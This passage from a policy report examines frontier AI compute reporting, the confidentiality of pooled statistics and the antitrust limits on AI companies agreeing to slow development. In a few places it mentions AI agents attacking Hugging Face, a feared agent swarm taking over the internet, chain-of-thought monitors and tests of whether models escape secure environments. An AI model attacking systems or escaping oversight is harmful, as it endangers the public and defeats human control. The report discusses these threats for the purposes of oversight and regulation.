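| Reward models, which score the attempts | 1 | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | 5 | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded |
| Recomputation | 6 | Excluded | Excluded |

The developer would report 2.7 × 10^26 to the Commission. Under the Forum's principles, it could justify any figure from 1.8 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26.

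Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer could train a parent model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a student model with 10^25. The Commission lets the developer leave the parent's training out of the student's total. This makes some sense for a threshold that applies to each model separately, but a government that wants to know how much training is going on would miss most of it.

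*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project uses. In a pool, this would overcount compute. If a developer distilled one parent model into five student models and added the parent's compute to each, the industry total would include the parent's training run five times.

The pool could avoid both errors by asking for a list of runs instead of one figure per model. Each run would appear once, with separate lines for the kinds of work in the table, and each model's entry would list the runs that produced it. The regulator could then calculate a model's compute under any legal definition, and the administrator could add up the runs without counting any twice. Failed runs would get their own line because they occupy chips, even though they may add nothing to a finished model, and a regulator that did not know about them could mistake them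 for hidden training.

### When should developers report, and to whom?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers make their first plans 3 to 12 months before training, with an approximate model size and the maximum available compute. They then settle the design and run small experiments. By the last two weeks before training, they have committed the chips and can estimate the total compute with high confidence. The paper recommends that they notify the Commission then, before they have used most of the compute.

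It also recommends that the notice contain the cluster's specifications, the expected efficiency, the shortest and longest planned durations, and an expected completion date. Rivals could use these details to predict a launch, so developers should send the notices straight to the regulator. The pool should handle only data on work already done, so that its administrator has no plans to leak.

The pool should also collect figures by calendar quarter, whether or not a run has finished. Erben and colleagues point out that developers may move towards continuous training, which has no clear beginning or end. Developers could still report each quarter how many chip-hours they used and for what.

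### Checking the reports

A developer might understate its compute to avoid regulation, or leave out a run. The easiest check is to calculate a run's compute twice, once from the chips and running time and once from the model's design. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the check will not catch fraud, because a dishonest developer can supply consistent false inputs for both calculations.

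Electricity use is harder to fake because the power company has its own meter. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run uses about 300 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported only half the chip-hours would have to explain the other half of the electricity. But it could say the chips were serving customers, and the meter reading could not disprove that.

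Chip purchases similarly set an upper limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an inspector adds up every declared and verified use of the chips and compares the total with what the chips could have done. For this comparison to work, the form must include recomputation, because a declared run of 10^25 operations might actually have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

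A small gap in the accounting can still hide a large training run. If the owner of the 100,000 chips accounts for 200 million of its 216 million chip-hours and attributes the rest to repairs and idle time, the missing 7% is enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, twice the European threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise argues that a small fraction of the world's total compute could fall within the margin of error of any verification method.

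Cloud companies already record how customers use their chips, for billing and to monitor performance. A customer that uses tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. Erben and colleagues think a regulator could use these records to check the size of training runs without relying on the developer, though a developer could split its work among several cloud companies. The records are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google.

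An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its systems, could catch some of what meters and purchase records miss. The evaluator could compare the cluster's job records for a few randomly chosen days with the quarterly form, which would show whether chips listed as serving customers had been training a model. Because evaluators would learn some of the most sensitive facts in the industry, a developer would have good reason to insist that they report discrepancies only to the regulator and not move to a competitor soon afterwards.

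Outside estimates are a weaker check. Epoch AI's best estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so a developer could report half its true compute without clearly contradicting them. The estimates are also not always independent. If a developer has published a figure for a model, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database, so a match may only show that the developer gave the same figure both times.

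Chips might eventually produce the records themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes on-chip meters, and software that detects large training runs from steady heavy use and the pattern of traffic between chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which a secure processor attached to each chip would pass on a "receipt" with every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total compute used to produce a finished model. These designs would mainly help with future hardware, so a pool that started now would have to rely on meters, invoices and inspections.

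A voluntary pool could do little more than expel a member that lied. The Commission, by contrast, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes, and under the AI Act it can fine them for supplying incorrect information.

Good confidentiality also makes reports more honest. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting business statistics, warns that companies may refuse to answer a survey, or give false answers if it is compulsory, when they expect rivals to work out their figures. A pool that leaks could therefore give the regulator worse data.

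### Why totals leak

Suppose three developers used 50, 45 and 5 units of compute, and the administrator publishes only the total of 100. The developer that used 45 can subtract its own figure and learn that the largest developer used at most 55, which is only 10% above its actual use.

Statistics offices use the p% rule to prevent this. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the next largest. The office may publish X only if

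X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

The left-hand side is what everyone else contributed. It is also the amount by which the developer with x₂ would overestimate x₁ if it subtracted its own figure from the total. If p is 15, the others in this example would have to contribute at least 7.5 units. They contributed 5, so the administrator should not publish the total.

A pool of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units passes because the three smallest developers contributed 35 units, far more than the 6 the rule requires. The developer with 25 can conclude only that the largest used at most 75, almost twice the true figure.

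This pool would still have failed the former American safe harbour, which allowed no company more than 25% of a statistic. The cap prevents a statistic from tracking one company too closely. When one developer contributes 40% of a total, changes in the total mostly reflect what that developer is doing, even if nobody can calculate its exact share. Six developers could meet the cap only if the largest used no more than 1.5 times the average, which seems unlikely because a few companies are building much larger clusters than the rest.

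The p% rule in its simple form also assumes that each developer knows only its own contribution. That is a poor assumption in AI, because some developers rent chips from companies that build competing models. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's and Amazon's data centres. Suppose the developer with 25 units also rents chips to those with 15 and 12. It then knows 52 of the 100 units and can lower its upper estimate of the largest contribution from 75 to 48. If the three smallest developers had all published their figures, anyone with the total could calculate the largest one's exactly. When the administrator applies the rule, it should therefore include on the left-hand side only contributions that rivals do not already know.

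*Magnitude tabular data* says that statistics offices must keep the value of p secret. A pool member that knew p could estimate a rival's use more closely. Suppose three developers used 45, 44 and 11 units. The total can be published at p = 15, because 11 is more than 15% of 45, which is 6.75. The developer with 44 would normally know only that the largest used at most 56. If it also knew p, it could infer from the total's publication that the third developer used at least 15% as much as the largest. The largest then used at most 56 / 1.15, or about 48.7, which is only 8% above the true figure. The administrator should therefore tell the regulator the value of p but keep it from the members.

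Breakdowns need the same care. If the administrator published a total and separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and withheld only the figure for synthetic data, anyone could find the missing figure by subtraction. The administrator would have to withhold a second figure.

### What two totals can reveal

Two consecutive totals can together reveal a developer's compute even if each total is safe on its own. In the earlier example, five developers use 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units in the first quarter. The largest then publicly announces that it is delaying its next run, and it does no training in the second quarter. The other four increase their combined compute by 5%, from 60 units to 63. The administrator publishes totals of 100 and 63, both of which pass the p% rule.

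A rival that assumes the other developers grew by between 0 and 10% can calculate that they used between 57 and 63 units in the first quarter, so the largest developer used between 37 and 43. The rival has found the true figure of 40 to within about 8% and confirmed that the delay was real, using only two industry totals from the administrator.

The administrator could withhold a total if one developer accounted for most of the change from the previous total. But rivals could infer from the gap that something unusual had happened. Annual totals on a fixed schedule are better, because they combine a developer's three-month pause with nine months of ordinary training. They would not hide a pause that lasted most of the year.

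### What rivals learn from each kind of release

The next table shows what the developer that used 25 units would learn about the largest developer, which used 40, under five forms of release.

| Release | What the developer with 25 units learns about the largest |
|---|---|
| Every developer's name and figure | It used 40 |
| Total of 100 | It used at most 75 |
| Total given as a range of 50 to 150 | It used at most 125 |
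| Total of 100, published a year late | It used at most 75 a year ago |
| Verdict that each developer stayed below a limit of 50 | It used less than 50 |

The pass-or-fail verdict contains no compute figures, but it puts a tighter upper bound on the largest developer's compute than the total does. It is also all competitors would need to enforce an agreed limit on training. Regulators can use such verdicts, for instance to decide whom to inspect, but members should not receive them.

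Developers could round the figures published under their names instead of hiding them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, uses criteria that include the number of chips and hardware hours, each to one significant figure. Rounding this way protects some companies much better than others. A figure of 100,000 chips could mean anything from 95,000 to 150,000, while 900,000 would mean 850,000 to 950,000, a proportionally narrower range.

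Ranges work well for totals, and REACH trustees already use them to keep chemical companies from seeing each other's tonnages. They are riskier for individual developers' figures. If each range ended at three times its starting point, a developer whose training compute grew four- or fivefold a year would move up a range about every nine months, and rivals could infer its compute almost exactly each time it moved. Very broad ranges avoid this but may be of little use to anyone. The EU's template for public summaries of training data puts all text datasets above 10 trillion tokens in the same band, which hardly distinguishes frontier models from each other.

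Delaying publication is most useful for training compute, because year-old figures describe runs several times smaller than current ones. It does less to hide the size of a cluster, which changes slowly. A long delay would not weaken oversight, since the regulator would receive the reports as soon as they were ready.

For most purposes, the best public release would be an annual total that is about a year old, given as a range if the exact figure fails the p% rule. Members should get it at the same time as everyone else.

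### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Developers may not trust any administrator with their figures. Secure multi-party computation lets them calculate a total without showing their own numbers to anyone. The simplest version splits each number into random pieces.

Suppose A, B and C used 50, 45 and 5 units and agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum. A picks two random numbers, 210 and 640, then chooses 200 as the third so that all three add up to 1,050, which ends in 050. A keeps one of the numbers and sends one each to B and C. B and C do the same with their own figures.

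| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 50 | 210 | 640 | 200 |
| B's figure, 45 | 500 | 300 | 245 |
| C's figure, 5 | 700 | 10 | 295 |
| Sum of the column, last three digits | 410 | 950 | 740 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 2,100, and the last three digits give the correct total of 100. B has seen only 640 from A and 10 from C, which look like random numbers.

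The Boston Women's Workforce Council used the same idea in 2016 to study the gender pay gap with payroll data from 69 employers. Software from Boston University disguised each employer's figures with random numbers before they left the employer's computer. An Estonian association of IT companies collected financial figures from competing members in a similar way in 2011.

The method hides each developer's input, but the total can still reveal information about it. B can subtract its own 45 from the total of 100 and learn that A used at most 55. The developers could solve this by programming the calculation to apply the p% rule first and withhold the total if the pool fails it.

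False figures are a bigger problem, since nobody else sees a developer's entry. Each developer could give the regulator an encrypted copy of its entry in advance, along with a proof that the same number went into the calculation. If the regulator later had doubts, it could require the developer to unlock the copy, then check the number against the developer's power bills and job records.

A regulator that already receives every developer's report has little need for this technique. It would be more useful in a voluntary pool, or where governments want a combined total but will not show each other their own companies' figures.

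### Who should run the pool?

No candidate for administrator is strong on independence, technical knowledge and legal power all at once.

| Administrator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Can the regulator use individual figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Understands how developers train models | Members fund and govern it | Only if members agree |
| Accounting firm | Experience with confidential audits | Members pay its fees; little knowledge of AI training | Only if its contract allows it |
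| Statistics office | Legal duty of confidentiality; skill at preventing leaks | Little knowledge of AI training | Usually not |
| Regulator | Can demand, check and punish | May publish too much | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum would be the natural body to revise the counting form, but it does not need to see developers' answers. Its directors come from the companies that would benefit most from seeing each other's figures, and even careful staff would find it awkward to refuse a director who asked for them.

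An accounting firm would keep the figures further from members, as Alexander Grant & Company did for CFC producers. But a firm that depends on developers for its fees may be slow to challenge their reports. Its independence would also mean little if the members still directed its work, as they did at AC-Treuhand.

Statistics offices have the most practice at deciding which totals are safe to publish. They must usually keep the underlying data confidential from other parts of government too. In the United States, a statistical agency that collects data under a promise of confidentiality may use the data only for statistics, and an official who discloses them can face up to five years in prison. Developers might therefore answer more honestly, but the agency could not warn a regulator that one company was starting an unusually large run.

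A regulator avoids this problem because it can use the same report for both oversight and statistics. It can also demand supporting records and fine a developer that lies. The main risk is that it will misjudge what to publish, as Denmark's Competition Council did with concrete prices, or share the data with an industry body that uses them for other purposes, as happened with British tractor registrations.

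Where a regulator can demand reports, as the Commission can, it would therefore be best for developers to report directly to the regulator on a form that the Forum helps to maintain, and for a statistics office to advise on whether each total is safe to publish. The US federal government has no such power, so an accounting firm could collect voluntary reports there, under a contract that gives the government every developer's figures and gives the members nothing before publication. The government should choose the firm, even if the developers pay for it.

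### Auditing the administrator

An outside auditor should check each year whether the pool's published totals still conceal each developer's figures. The auditor could hire analysts to try to estimate those figures from the totals and everything else a well-informed rival would have, including its own compute figures, Epoch AI's estimates, company announcements and figures for any customers to whom it rents chips. If the analysts could estimate a developer's compute to within, say, 15%, the administrator should publish less detail or wait longer before publishing.

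The auditor should also check who opened which reports and read every message between the administrator and the members. A developer might ask whether an unexpected fall in the total was an error, and even a brief answer could reveal which rival had stopped training.

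## May frontier AI companies share these figures to slow development together?

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for the industry to slow down together. Companies that agreed to do so would want to know which rivals had stopped training, but a well-designed pool would keep them from finding out. In the United States, rivals that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking competition law, even if they sincerely want to prevent accidents. Each company may slow down on its own, and companies have some room to agree on safety rules.

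### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

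His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, much the same access as employees to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

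The second step raises the competition problems. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the compute they use for training, the nature and structure of their training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. The first limit could work with one number per run. The second would need more detail, such as when each stage began and whether the developer stopped for safety tests. The third would be the hardest to check with compute statistics, because an agent that designs a better training method may use the same chips as one that fixes payroll software.

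Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) put more weight on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and the government could temporarily halt development of a dangerous model. Under such rules, developers would have to prove their compliance to officials rather than to each other.

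Anthropic also slowed down on its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

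Outsiders cannot easily check either promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original start date. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the stock-market prospectus it filed in October. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company alone decides when the delay ends.

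Embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay if they had access to a cluster's job records. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with assessors from four organisations. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. Assessors from one group, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

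Evaluators' reports can also reveal a company's progress to its rivals. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate helped the public understand how quickly AI was advancing, but it also gave every competitor recent information about one company's pace, which a carefully run data pool would never have released.

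### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, "and other measurements". They would not exceed a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then

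log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to this number, so a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the equivalent is about 2.1 tokens.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By* reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says that powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

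He did not propose a number or a date for the first limit (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). His one example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal does not specify who would verify that developers had reached the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

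A perplexity limit would account for gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute limit misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a METR researcher who made a similar point in a personal comment.

But the new measure does not capture progress made after pre-training. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph because most of the improvement between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A developer that reached an agreed perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by other means.

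Companies would also struggle to compare their scores. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If the first divides the text into 240 tokens and the second into 300, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.80, so the second looks much stronger. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would give 0.24 for both.

Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training, which it could hardly give to competitors. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself listed differences in developers' training and test data among the measure's weaknesses. A common limit would probably need an outside body to keep a test text secret and run every developer's model on it. That body would know how good each model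 was before it went on sale.

OpenAI published its own scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says developers usually treat such data as trade secrets, and Pachocki accepted that publishing it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publication is easier to defend than a private exchange, but rivals can still learn about future products from scores for unreleased models. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to OpenAI's proposal.

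### The Standards Authority and the White House Accord

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a government-backed body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would pay for it, independent experts would hold a majority on its board, and companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

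The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

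Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan did not yet specify any enforcement powers. The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December.

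李 lists four planned tasks: supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, clarifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would share that work with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Collecting compute statistics is not on the list, but the Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and might ask for compute figures to do that, since most existing laws use a compute threshold.

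President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it relies on self-regulation. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Altman has linked OpenAI's perplexity proposal to the companies' promise in the accord to develop standards and best practices.

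| Proposal | What it covers | Figures it would need | Who would receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Limits on compute, training runs and AI-led research | Size, timing and stages of runs; records of AI research work | Embedded evaluators; other companies would want at least their verdict |
| Amodei, November | Legal waiting periods and a government power to halt development | Risk assessments; dates when models finish training and enter research use | Government and evaluators |
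| Pachocki | A ceiling on how well models predict text | Perplexity of new models, probably before release | Everyone, if others follow OpenAI |
| Standards Authority | Testing, incident reports, audits | Test results and incident details | Testers and auditors, perhaps the Authority |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal safety controls | Evidence that the controls work | Each company's auditor and board |

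Only Amodei's September plan and Pachocki's proposal would give competitors a reason to want each other's figures. Under the other proposals, an auditor or official could check a company's training without telling rivals anything about it.

### Is a slower pace a restriction on output?

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn horizontal limits on output under the per se rule. Under that rule, developers could not defend their agreement by arguing that it had prevented a disaster.

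Slowing development together would make customers wait longer for better models. The companies could argue that this does not limit output, since each could still serve any number of customers with the models it already has. But Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement on the quality or pace of production like one on quantity.

The legal risk also depends on how firmly companies commit to pausing. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and the most risk if companies formally promise to pause.

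As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. Felstead sees a basic conflict because the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

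*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition, so engineers who thought it too dangerous for their profession had to make that case to Congress.

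AI developers can try to distinguish the case. Felstead suggests a court might be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. This argument has some force, but it does not separate AI from engineering very clearly. Collapsing bridges also kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court still refused to let the profession decide there should be less competition.

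### How safety rules could pass

Developers have a better argument if their limit is part of a project that needs it. In *NCAA*, the Court applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule to the association's limit on televised football games, because a sports league cannot exist without some common rules. It still struck the limit down because the league did not need it.

Suppose six developers set up a joint laboratory to test whether models can escape from a secure environment. They agree not to release a model until the laboratory has tested it, which takes 30 days. Each still decides how large a model to train and when to submit it. The delay restricts competition a little, but the joint testing would be much less useful if members could release their models before getting the results.

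Now suppose the same developers agree not to train any model with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP before 2028. The laboratory can do its testing without this limit, so including the limit in the same contract would not help justify it. A court could allow the testing and condemn the limit.

Pachocki's proposal falls between the two because his limits would end when developers reached a safety milestone, which gives the limits a purpose other than restricting supply. But if the developers also chose the milestone and judged whether they had reached it, they could keep the limits as long as it suited them. The safety purpose would be more credible if an outside body with no stake in the companies made those decisions.

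Even under the rule of reason, developers would need to show a benefit to competition. They could say that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, or that joint testing costs less and lets smaller companies enter the market. They would find it harder to get credit for protecting bystanders. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts and agencies from weighing benefits to bystanders against lost competition. The contributor also worried that if safety could justify less competition, companies would ask for the same treatment for many other social aims.

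Holland & Knight compare describing a joint project as a collective slowdown with describing it as a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timeline. The second description is much safer legally, as long as the companies really do set their own timelines.

### Why a lawful data channel doesn't protect the limit

An agreement to share figures and an agreement to limit training must each be lawful on its own. Suppose every developer lawfully reports its compute only to the Commerce Department, which publishes nothing. If the developers then privately agree to stay below 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they have broken the Sherman Act even though none has seen another's figures. American law punishes the agreement itself, even if the developers have no good way to enforce it.

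The limit can also change how a court sees the reports. Annual industry totals look harmless on their own, but they become part of the evidence of a cartel if a developer uses them to complain that someone has exceeded a secret limit. A pass-or-fail verdict used in the same way would also become part of that evidence.

An evaluator that checks whether a company follows its own safety policy is doing ordinary auditing, but it starts to resemble AC-Treuhand, the consultancy that administered cartels, if it knowingly tells a group of competitors whether each has kept to an unlawful joint limit. METR or Apollo Research would therefore need to know the purpose of a pacing commitment before agreeing to monitor compliance with it.

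The problem largely disappears if a statute sets the limit. Felstead notes that developers who stop because the law requires it are plainly not conspiring. The regulator can check each company's figures and punish any company that exceeds the limit. Competitors would not need to see each other's figures, though each would have to trust the regulator to catch the others.

### The carmakers' agreement on clean exhaust

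European competition authorities have already dealt with companies that agreed not to improve their products. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to clean it further.

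In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market division, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. A later group of companies could not expect the same reduction.

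The Commission objected to only some of what the carmakers had done together. They could lawfully standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, set quality standards for the fluid, and develop a shared software platform for controlling the dose. These projects helped the system work without stopping any company from building a cleaner car. Common methods for counting compute or measuring perplexity would similarly leave developers free to compete.

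An AI safety standard could go wrong the way the car agreement did. Suppose developers adopt Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as a common minimum and quietly agree not to wait longer. A company could then no longer attract cautious customers by offering a 60-day wait. A common minimum is much easier to defend if companies remain free to exceed it and advertise that they do.

A perplexity limit is even closer to the car case because it directly caps how good a product may be. Supporters could fairly reply that the carmakers agreed to pollute more than they had to, while AI developers would give up some capability to make the world safer. European law allows for this argument in Article 101(3), which permits a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. But the companies must prove all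 four conditions, and the last would be difficult to prove if every frontier developer accepted the same limit.

The United States brought a similar case in 1969, when the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing. Their trade association had presented the arrangement as cooperation to solve the smog problem, which is a reason to look at how companies carry out a safety agreement as well as its stated purpose.

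### Should Congress grant a waiver?

The best argument for a waiver is that competition may keep a company from being cautious on its own. If Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks and nobody else does, it may lose much of its lead to a less careful competitor. In June, before Amodei's essays, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Exchanging such promises is legally risky under current law. Felstead says a company's lawyers would fear triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general even if the company might eventually win.

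PYMNTS reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers. The Banks–Schiff proposal would partly meet his request because it covers joint limits on training.

Others think safety talks need no waiver. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are planning the Standards Authority without one, which suggests they think at least some common standards are already lawful. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also opposed an exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. One contributor warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

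This view works well for testing methods, incident reports and common definitions. It is less useful to companies that want to agree on a slower pace, the coordination that Amodei called legally challenging. Guidance could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause, but it could not bind the courts. Companies could also ask for a business review letter, but the reply may come too slowly for a fast-moving industry, and one contributor asked the agencies for "prompt (!) responses".

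According to Law360, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for the broad exemption that the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes an exemption, calling it a ruse, and argues that companies can hold properly structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Useful work could then begin at once, but without an exemption the companies could not safely agree on a joint limit.

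Two objections that predate the 2026 waiver request, one about self-interest and one about competition law, also apply to it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", including the laws on unfair competition.

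Capture could work through thresholds, because the Standards Authority would help decide which models need evaluation. If it set the threshold low, small companies would have to pay for tests and audits that Google can easily afford. If it set the threshold just above a rival's best model, the rival could avoid the rules until it built a model that crossed the threshold. 李 reports that the Authority did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in its first evaluations, and that some people in the industry feared they would have little say in the standards.

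Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, makes a milder version of the argument in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks that many people in AI companies sincerely believe their warnings, but that their employers also face cheaper competitors and "don't have huge moats". The article cites a Mozilla estimate that in September the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months.

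That estimate also weakens the case that a joint pause would protect the leaders from competition. If the American companies all delayed their next models by 60 to 90 days and open-weight developers carried on, the leaders would save money on training during the delay but lose about half to three-quarters of their lead. They would have a stronger commercial motive to pause if the rules also bound outsiders, as legislation would, or if customers refused to buy models that lack the Authority's approval.

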